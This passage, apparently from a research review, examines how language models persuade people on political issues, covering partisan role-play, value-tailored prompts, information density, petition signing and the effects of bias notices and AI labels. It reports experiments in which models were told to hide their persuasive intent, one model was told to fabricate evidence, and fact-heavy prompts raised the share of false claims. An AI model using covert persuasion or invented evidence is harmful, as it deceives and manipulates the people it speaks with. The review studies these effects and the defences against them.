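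The comparison between aligned and misaligned role-play may be a somewhat better test. If writing as a Republican made readers about six points less likely to guess "Democrat," then aligned and misaligned messages differed by about 12 points in perceived party. The expected gain would be about 1.2 points, close to the combined estimate of 1.1 points for the two directions. But the interval around that estimate includes zero, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

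Perceived party is also an imperfect measure of similarity. A reader may like familiar wording without recognizing the author's party, in which case the calculation understates what role-play could do. Being convinced may also have influenced the guesses, because participants guessed the party after giving their opinions, and someone whom a message has just convinced may assume that its author shares their politics. At the end of the survey, 18.8 percent of those who had read messages in a Democratic voice, and 25.3 percent of those who had read messages in a Republican one, picked an AI language model as the most likely author.

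The weak manipulation matters much less for the other route to persuasion, through arguments and values, because a Republican can find an argument about national strength convincing without wondering who wrote it. The role-play prompt included instructions to make such arguments, and low recognition doesn't explain why the messages still did no better on average than plain ones.

The role-played messages may have used poorly chosen arguments. The survey never asked readers whether a message appealed to things they cared about, so there is no equivalent check on the values the messages appealed to.

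### Did GPT-4 misrepresent the parties?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations for the limited benefit of role-play. GPT-4 may not have encoded the real beliefs and values of each party's supporters, and they cite the 46 percent figure as evidence. Alternatively, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kind of answers people rate highly, may have reduced each party to one typical voice that readers found stereotyped and off-putting.

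The recognition figure only weakly supports the first explanation. Low recognition was partly an intended result of the ban on party cues. Readers also recognized the consultants as Democrats only 40.6 percent of the time, less often than they recognized GPT-4's imitation of a Democrat. Nobody had asked the consultants to write as Democrats, but if real partisans can score that low, a low score is little evidence of whether a model understands a party.

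An earlier experiment had a better benchmark because it also tested text written by people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real survey respondents, including their party, ideology, race and gender. GPT-3 then listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as the respondents had done. The researchers showed 7,675 of the human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people, who guessed whether each writer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. They guessed correctly for 52.8 percent of GPT-3's lists and 60.1 percent of the human ones, when random guessing would give 33 percent.

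So a model from 2020 could produce partisan text that was nearly as recognizable as text by real partisans. But a writer's allegiance shows easily in a description of the two parties. One persona, a strong Republican, described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Allegiance is much harder to show in 170 words about vaccine mandates. Real partisans are also often hard to identify (the human figure was 60.1 percent), so there is no reason to expect a faithful imitation to score 100 percent.

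Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 predict how people voted in three presidential elections. Its predictions matched the reported votes of 97 percent of strong partisans, but only 53 to 62 percent of independents. They concluded that the model could reproduce the attitudes of many American subgroups, a property they called algorithmic fidelity.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which simulated respondents matched people on some outcomes and distorted groups on others. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up such simulations. The setups that most often outperformed a human comparison sample mostly used little or no demographic information, which casts some doubt on the idea that the persona explains their performance.

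The main source for both of the explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues offer is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, they scored the match as

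$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, for example by pretending to be a Democrat. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's real answers, but they still represented some groups much better than others. This gives some support to the first explanation, but GPT-4 was not among the nine models.

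### Flattened partisans

Santurkar and colleagues found the flattening in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. On most questions, it put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Its answers tended to match the most common view among liberals and moderates, such as approval of Joe Biden, and left out the views of the many people in those groups who disagreed.

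A flattened model can still score well on alignment. Suppose half of a party's supporters choose the first of four answers and half choose the second. A model that always gives the first answer has a $W$ of 0.5 and a score of about 0.83, even though it never gives the other half's answer.

This finding has limited relevance to role-play because it concerns the answers text-davinci-003 gave when it was not assigned a persona. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether results from multiple-choice questions carry over to longer text.

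In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) measured how much more favorably partisans rate their own party than the other party's supporters rate it. They used several models without feedback training because they expected such training to reduce the differences between people. When one of these models, Mistral-Small, was given only a short description such as "You are a Republican," its personas showed about a quarter of the gap found among real partisans. When it was given a long backstory in the form of an interview transcript, they showed more than 60 percent of the gap. Republican personas generally matched real people less well than Democratic personas did.

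Kang and colleagues also tested personas built with GPT-4o, a feedback-trained model. These personas came closer to the real gap for both Republicans and Democrats, but their answers varied only about half as much as people's did. This is what the flattening explanation predicts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training, because GPT-4o also followed a different method, first writing expert reflections on each backstory and then reasoning about the likely answer.

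Newer models still exaggerate party differences. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the demographic profiles of real respondents to three US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it did in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. The gap between its Democrats and Republicans was more than twice the human one, and opinions within each party varied less than half as much as they did among real respondents. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made the answers more uniform. Telling a model that real people often hold mixed views helped mainly by making its answers more random.

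The details of a persona also matter. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from a national election survey and asked them to rate both parties from 0 to 100. Personas with a full set of political statements exaggerated the gap between the two ratings by 15 points. Removing the lists of people and groups that each persona loved or hated brought the gap back to the level in the survey. But every Democratic persona still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican personas described Democrats in similar terms. These descriptions softened only when the researchers also removed the party label.

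The GPT-4 prompt in the persuasion experiment put the word "partisan" before a party label, so some caricature in the messages is quite plausible. This leaves open whether caricature explains the result.

One reason to doubt that the messages were caricatures is that a caricature should be easy to recognize, and these messages weren't. But they could still have been caricatures if the ban on party cues removed the slogans and left a narrow, predictable set of arguments. Readers may also have a distorted picture of the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats guessed that Republicans' support for environmental protection averaged 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Republicans' own answers averaged 3.73. Readers with such expectations could fail to recognize an accurate imitation of a Republican and find a stereotyped one convincing.

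Flattening also may not make a message less persuasive overall. A single message sent to thousands of Republicans cannot suit all of them, and the most common view in the party may be the best one to aim for. Such a message would be less persuasive to readers far from that view. On average, aligned role-play did about as well as the plain prompt, whereas it should have done worse if stereotypes had put off most readers.

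The evidence on models therefore supports the flattening explanation better than the idea that models don't know what partisans believe. But nearly all of it comes from survey answers, and no one has shown that a flattened voice makes a message less persuasive.

### Making role-play recognizable

A stronger test of the similarity principle would use messages that readers recognize as partisan. One way to get them is to give the model examples of how partisans write. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) replying to posts about the 2024 US election. When DeepSeek received only a user's political leaning, about 45 percent of its replies for Republican users came across as Republican. When it also received the user's biography and 30 past posts, the figure rose to 95 percent.

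An automated classifier made those judgments, and it counted a reply as partisan only if the reply expressed support for a party or its candidates. The GPT-4 prompt banned that kind of cue. The increase to 95 percent therefore doesn't show that examples would produce a subtle partisan voice that people recognize.

The examples that make role-play recognizable may also make it a worse imitation, because they led the models to exaggerate. DeepSeek's replies used hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often as real users' replies did, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. Several models also became more abusive. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

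Long backstories are another option, but they can introduce bias when a model writes them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that personas became more upbeat and emotional as models supplied more of the detail, with words such as "love," "proud" and "community" appearing often. This biased the opinions the personas then expressed. Backstories from real interviews might avoid some of this bias.

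A partisan label alone changes how a model responds to political text. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open models that they were left-leaning or right-leaning social media users, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse various messages. For tweets about the war in Ukraine that used techniques such as loaded language or appeals to fear, left-leaning personas averaged 2.41 and right-leaning ones 3.43. For tweets without these techniques, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.36 and 3.43. The pattern was weaker for news articles.

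These ratings are of other people's messages, and there are no human ratings to compare them with, so they don't show how the personas would write or whether the personas exaggerate. They suggest that emotive wording could distinguish partisan voices better than the measured style of a 170-word argument. A researcher who used such wording would also need to use it in the plain messages. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure the effect of fear and name-calling.

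Researchers could screen messages cheaply with a language model before showing them to anyone. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-4o or a smaller open model predicts a person's party from their posts and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. An experimenter could generate a few hundred role-played messages and keep those that a model identifies with confidence. Human readers would still have to confirm that these messages sound partisan, because a model may detect patterns that people miss.

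The readers who judge the messages should be separate from the participants whose opinions the experiment measures, so that the guesses and opinions cannot influence each other. They could read each message once, guess the author's party, and rate how similar the author seems to themselves and how much they share the author's values. The researchers should report the results by position and by the reader's own party, and compare them with results for messages that real Democrats and Republicans wrote on the same issues.

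GPT-4's role-play raised recognition by six points over the plain prompt. If a shared party adds 10 points of persuasion, an experiment with a sample the size of the 2023 one would need an increase of about 22 points to have a good chance of detecting the benefit of role-play.

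## Prompts that appeal to the reader's values or personal details

The role-play prompt assigned GPT-4 a party and told it to choose arguments that the party's supporters would find convincing. Several later experiments tried a similar approach without assigning a party. Researchers told models to appeal to a reader's values, or gave them facts about the reader, and compared the results with those of simpler prompts. This mostly made little difference, and in the largest test, telling models to appeal to values made them slightly less persuasive.

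### Seven strategies against a basic prompt

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports that test. In three experiments, UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people on 707 political positions. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

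The researchers gave each model a position to argue for and told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They then added one of eight further instructions at random. The basic prompt told the model only to "be as persuasive as you can." The other seven told it to play a canvasser who specializes in a particular strategy.

The table compares these seven strategies with the basic prompt, in points on a 0–100 scale. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used four proprietary models: GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. A claim is a factual statement that someone could check.

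| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference, all experiments | Difference, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Lead with facts and studies that are new to the person | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
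| Norms | Show that people in the person's community agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about someone's experience | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's values and connect the issue to them | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views first and argue later | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic prompt | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

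Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, so the information prompt was 27 percent more persuasive.

Moral reframing is the strategy most like the way role-play affects which arguments a model chooses. Telling a model to use it reduced its persuasive effect by an estimated 0.78 points compared with no extra instruction (95 percent confidence interval about 0.3 to 1.2). The model was still persuasive, with an effect of roughly 7.6 points.

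Most of the evidence for this deficit comes from the third experiment. The first two experiments produced three estimates for moral reframing, because the first included two conversations. All three were negative, between −0.25 and −0.77 points, but none was significant. Their precision-weighted average is −0.46, with an interval from about −1.0 to just above zero, so it is unclear whether moral reframing hurts models in general or mainly the four models in the third experiment. A meaningful gain looks unlikely, since none of the four estimates across the three experiments was positive.

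The wording of the prompt may explain part of the poor result. The model had to begin by "exploring what fundamental moral values shape their worldview," listen for words related to fairness, care or loyalty, and present the issue in those terms. Someone who spends two of seven turns discussing their values hears fewer arguments. With the deep canvassing prompt, which did worst, the model also had to ask questions before arguing. Partisan role-play avoids this delay because the model guesses the reader's values from their party and starts arguing immediately.

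Another possibility is that the models were bad at moral reframing. The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for each strategy, and by its grades the models mostly used the one in their prompt. But no human checked those grades, and a grader that looks for moral language may not detect whether the appeal is any good. The researchers also suggest that some psychological strategies may work less well for an AI than for a person, for example because people see AI as less empathic. The result therefore shows how well these models used moral reframing when told to, but doesn't establish how well the technique works when skilled people use it.

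### Why facts may have worked better

The researchers' explanation is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

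This gives a rough prediction for any strategy:

$$\text{expected difference} \approx 0.30 \times (\text{claims with the strategy} - \text{claims with the basic prompt})$$

Moral reframing produced on average about 1.2 fewer factual claims per conversation than the basic prompt. For that difference, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.4 points, roughly half the observed deficit of 0.78. The smaller number of claims could therefore explain part of moral reframing's poor result, but probably not all of it.

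The norms prompt fits the explanation worst. In the third experiment, it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 for the basic prompt, so the formula predicts a gain of about 2.3 points. Instead, the norms prompt did 0.9 points worse than the basic prompt. Many of its claims were presumably about how many people agree with the position, and people may find those less convincing than facts about the policy itself.

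All seven strategies did worse in the third experiment than their claim counts would predict. The formula predicts a gain of 5.2 points for the information prompt, but the actual gain was 2.8. These models seem to have had some advantage with the basic prompt that claim counts don't capture. Perhaps they were good at choosing their own approach, and detailed instructions interfered with that. A plain prompt to a capable model is a demanding baseline, which partisan role-play also has to beat.

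There is strong evidence that information density predicts persuasion, but weaker evidence that it causes persuasion. Across the prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide interval (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts to compare. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for studies and expert opinions also changes the tone of the conversation and makes the model sound more authoritative, and either change might persuade people.

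Two further analyses support the explanation. Across all the randomized conditions, including the model, its training and the prompt, differences in information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also predicted persuasion well, although people who have just changed their minds may be more likely to say they learned something.

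The extra facts were often wrong. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. For Grok-3, the figures were 45 and 73 percent. The information prompt also increased GPT-4o's claims per conversation from about 9 to 28, so its inaccurate claims rose from roughly 2 to 10 or 11. A version of GPT-4o with web search judged the accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers.

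False claims do not seem to explain why the information prompt is persuasive. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. With this instruction, the model was not significantly more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 points, P = 0.157). The test is fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

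### Giving the model facts about the reader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested tailoring by giving some models information about the person they were talking to. In the first experiment, this was the person's initial rating of the position and their written explanation of that rating. The second and third experiments added the person's age, gender, education, ideology and party, along with details such as how important the issue was to them. The researchers also used this information to fine-tune models and to train a system that picked the most promising of several candidate replies.

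Conversations without tailoring had an effect of 8.5 points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made models about 5 percent more persuasive. In 11 comparisons for different models and training methods, the largest gain was 0.94 points.

Eight of those comparisons come from the second and third experiments, in which the model received the person's party, ideology and reasons. Weighting them by precision gives an average gain of about 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Aligned role-play supplies only the party. If all three pieces of information together add half a point, the party label alone probably adds less.

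The GPT-4 role-play experiment was far too small to rule out a gain of that size. With the same design, it would have needed about 40,000 people across the two conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of half a point.

Tailoring also failed to produce a clear gain in an American experiment that is closer to the role-play one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 participants). They randomly assigned people to a control condition or to one of four approaches:

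- A single generic message with strong arguments.
- A single message tailored to the person's survey answers.
- A six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly.
- A six-turn "motivational interview," in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had predicted that persuasion would increase in that order. On immigration, the interview did not significantly change attitudes. The significant effects averaged about 2.5 to 4 points.

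Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches. Their null result therefore rules out only the larger benefits that theories of customization tend to predict, and tailoring could still produce a gain of half a point.

To see how tailoring had changed the messages, they also had another model, GPT-4o, summarize each message's main argument in one sentence, then mapped the summaries by similarity of meaning. The full texts of generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but the summaries overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation for each reader while making much the same argument.

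This makes the experiment a good test of tailored presentation but not of tailored arguments. With role-play, too, a campaigner who asks for a Republican argument may expect different reasons but get the usual ones reworded. Applying the same method to the messages from the role-play experiment would show whether GPT-4 made different arguments as a Democrat than as a Republican.

The two teams got different results on whether conversations persuade people more than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but their conversations were short, and they note that longer ones might have worked better.

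### Studies that did find gains from tailoring

Earlier studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to readers makes them more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which messages tailored by a language model did little better than generic ones, and other work that found significant benefits. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes the same disagreement and lists 2024 studies led by Salvi, Matz and Simchon among those that consider AI tailoring powerful.

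Differences between models could explain some of the disagreement. According to Chen and colleagues, the Matz and Simchon teams used models based on GPT-3, while Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4. A more capable model may write generic messages that are already hard to improve, so tailoring would add less. No one has tested this by running the same tailoring experiment on old and new models.

Sample size could also matter. Suppose the true gain is 0.43 points and an experiment estimates it with a standard error of 1 point. An estimated gain will be significant only if it is at least 1.96 points, more than four times the true gain. Small experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published. These are reasons to give more weight to the larger sample, though they don't show that any particular positive result is wrong.

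A value-matched conversation can look very effective when it is compared with no conversation, as in an experiment on transgender rights. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave 2,877 American adults a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. Half then had a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which used their answers to present transgender rights in terms of each person's dominant values. The others had no conversation. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had faded a week later.

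No participants had a generic conversation for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether matching people's values contributed anything. In the UK experiments, a moral reframing conversation was also much more persuasive than no conversation, but it was less persuasive than one using the basic prompt, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Crabtree and colleagues measured how closely each transcript matched the person's values. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate changes in attitude. This is only suggestive, because people who talk openly about their values may both give the model more information to use and be easier to persuade. People also dropped out of the conversation group more often (12.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group), although the main results held up after the researchers adjusted for this.

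### Newer models respond differently to the same prompt

The information prompt's advantage has not held up across models. Chen and colleagues gave newer models either the information prompt or a plain request to persuade in August and November 2025. Their American participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The researchers measured the percentage of participants who took the chatbot's side, so their percentage points aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale.

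| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Neither prompt was better on average across the models. The information prompt nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, the most persuasive model in November with the plain prompt. It also reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain. In August, both were under 1 point, well within the range of chance.

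This is surprising because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was one of the models that benefited most from the information prompt in the UK experiments, where its effect rose from 10.5 points with the other prompts to 15.5. The same prompt made GPT-4.5's successor less persuasive, but the issues, countries and outcome measures also differed, so the change of model may not be the whole explanation.

To look for reasons for their results, Chen and colleagues had one model propose ten persuasion strategies from a sample of transcripts and another rate each of 4,790 conversations for those strategies. Citing sources and numbers had essentially no association with how far people's attitudes moved. Urging people to do something specific, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain prompt.

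These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded. Still, the lack of any link between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers fits poorly with the information density explanation, which predicts that conversations with more facts should persuade more. Use of sources and numbers is an imperfect measure of information density, though, since a model can make many factual claims without naming a source.

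The ratings also showed that models appealed to morals and values more under the plain prompt than under the information prompt, so a plain request to persuade evidently produces more than a neutral list of facts. Messages from role-play and plain prompts may therefore both appeal to values, in which case comparing them measures only the benefit of fitting those appeals to a party.

### Changing opinions and getting signatures

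Campaigns usually want people to act, and the prompt that best changes opinions may be poor at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models encourage UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

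Their second experiment, in March 2026, tested eight strategies on 9,950 participants. The information prompt was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A combined prompt that let the model choose among the other strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Prompts that had people plan when and how they would act, or make a series of increasingly specific commitments, raised it by about 21 points.

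One prompt came fairly close to an appeal to identity by telling the model to encourage people to see themselves as the kind of person who turns values into action. It ranked above the information prompt and below the three most effective ones, so its effect on signing was between 16 and 21 points. However, the identity was the participant's, and the model did not present itself as a member of any group.

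Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing (*r* = 0.18). An earlier experiment with 15 conditions gave a similar result (*r* = 0.05). Both correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. An approximate 95 percent interval for the first runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The information prompt's poor ranking is better evidence that the two outcomes can diverge.

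Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among those who did. The GPT-4 experiment measured only opinions, and aligned role-play addresses readers who often already agree with their party. A model writing as a fellow Democrat might therefore do little to change a Democrat's mind about deportations but still make that person more likely to sign a petition or donate, though no experiment has tested this.

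### What carries over to partisan role-play

Role-play, moral reframing and tailoring all rely on the idea that a model persuades better if it chooses arguments to suit its audience. Moral reframing and tailoring achieved little, so the lack of a clear gain from aligned role-play is not very surprising.

Role-play could also make messages less persuasive by leaving less room for factual claims. GPT-4's messages were about 170 words long whether or not it was assigned a party, so any words used to sound Republican left fewer for facts. If each claim added 0.30 points in short messages too, which nobody has shown, losing two claims would reduce the effect by about 0.6 points and could cancel a real benefit from the partisan voice. Counting the claims in the 54 messages GPT-4 wrote for the experiment would show whether the role-play messages contained fewer.

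Other parts of the evidence apply less well to role-played messages. The comparison of strategies comes entirely from conversations, in which a model can respond to objections and adjust its approach as it learns about the person, while a role-played message has to work on the first attempt. The UK experiments also covered hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar and less divisive than vaccine mandates or election fraud, and British party loyalties may matter less or differently. The single messages that Argyle and colleagues tested are the closest match, because GPT-4 wrote them for Americans, on divisive subjects and without explicit group cues.

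The biggest difference is that none of these models was assigned a party. Seven of the prompts in the UK experiments assigned the role of a canvasser, which doesn't indicate which party the canvasser supports. The results therefore bear on whether arguments persuade better when they suit the reader's values or circumstances, but they provide no evidence on whether people are more receptive to an argument when they believe its author is on their side.

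## What readers are told about the AI's political side

GPT-4's role-play barely changed what readers believed about the author's party, partly because the prompts banned overt party cues. A more direct way to change that belief is to tell people which side an AI is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people were harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

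### A notice that ChatGPT favors the other party

The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 US participants. Each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. The model, GPT-4.1, had three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view and was instructed not to make up evidence.

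Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens at random:

- The control screen gave no information about bias.
- An undirected notice explained that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies work to reduce bias, and that ChatGPT's answers are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth."
- A light out-party notice warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party's side and that its answers might too. Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one.
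- A heavy out-party notice gave a similar warning and added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photo of Altman with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo with Trump.

With no notice, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the light notice, a 23 percent reduction in persuasion (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 35), and by 0.86 points after the heavy one, a 28 percent reduction (16 to 40). The details about Altman added little to the effect. The undirected notice made no detectable difference.

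None of the notices made ChatGPT more persuasive. But none claimed that it favored the participant's own party, so the experiment can't show whether such a notice would have made it more persuasive.

The percentages may understate the effect of the out-party notices. People qualified by expressing at least moderate agreement with a misconception, and some would probably have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so this drop can't be separated from ChatGPT's effect. If it accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in the control group, ChatGPT's real effect was 1.0 point, and the heavy notice removed about 34 percent of it.

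Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them, but the effects of the notices did not differ significantly between the two parties. The effects were also not limited to strong partisans or to people whose misconception matched their party's usual position.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also studied how people behaved in the conversations by having GPT-5 mini compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. After the heavy notice, participants wrote more and argued more, but they were not more dismissive.

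DiGiuseppe and Robison think this best fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party's side against an opponent. But ordinary caution could look much the same, since someone who has just read that a source may be slanted has good reason to question it harder. Weaker persuasion may also cause some of the pushback, because people who remain unconvinced have more to argue about.

### Labels and warnings that don't mention a party

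Telling people only that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, and almost exactly as persuasive as those with no label. Older readers, a partial exception, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

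*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a similar label in live conversations and compared it with a disclosure of the chatbot's goal. A recent OpenAI model argued for one of 60 policies with 1,500 UK adults, using the information prompt from the earlier UK experiments. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label.

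A third group saw the same label, the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and a warning that it would not admit to trying to persuade them. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. Everyone in the experiment already knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who had reason to expect persuasion became more resistant when they learned the details.

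Like the Americans who read the heavy notice, these participants did not withdraw. They sent slightly more messages than the control group and reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. They also rated it colder and more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their AI label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 percent said they had talked to one. This explanation fits the written messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested less well. Without a label, 39 percent of their readers thought a person had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet it didn't change how persuasive the messages were. Perhaps readers judged the arguments on their merits and didn't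 much care who had written them.

Images are different because they can serve as evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' central claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

A vaguer warning may also make an AI less persuasive, although these results might suggest that people must learn its party or purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information," that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue. The warning mentioned no party and did not reveal what this particular model would do.

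This general warning reduced attitude change by about 46 percent across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on 15 political topics. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the model would argue for. This made no significant difference (*P* = 0.86), but the uncertainty is roughly 3 points in either direction, so a moderate extra effect is still possible.

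| What people learned | Change in persuasion | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI is perfectly neutral | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The AI leans toward the opposing party | −23% (light), −28% (heavy) | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| An AI wrote the message | None detected | Gallegos and colleagues |
| The chatbot is an AI | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| The chatbot is an AI with instructions to change their opinion | About −50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
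| People can prompt AIs to persuade or manipulate | About −46% | Orchinik and Rand |

The percentages come from different issues, models and measures, so ranking them means little. They do show that a warning can work without mentioning a party. The undirected notice in the ChatGPT experiment may have failed because it reassured readers by describing diverse training data and companies' efforts to reduce bias, while Orchinik and Rand raised the possibility of manipulation. The difference in effect between the undirected and out-party notices could therefore be partly due to how alarming they were.

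### Party cues from human politicians

Research on human politicians distinguishes between two ways a party cue can influence people: by changing their opinions directly and by changing how they respond to an argument. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested both on 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*.

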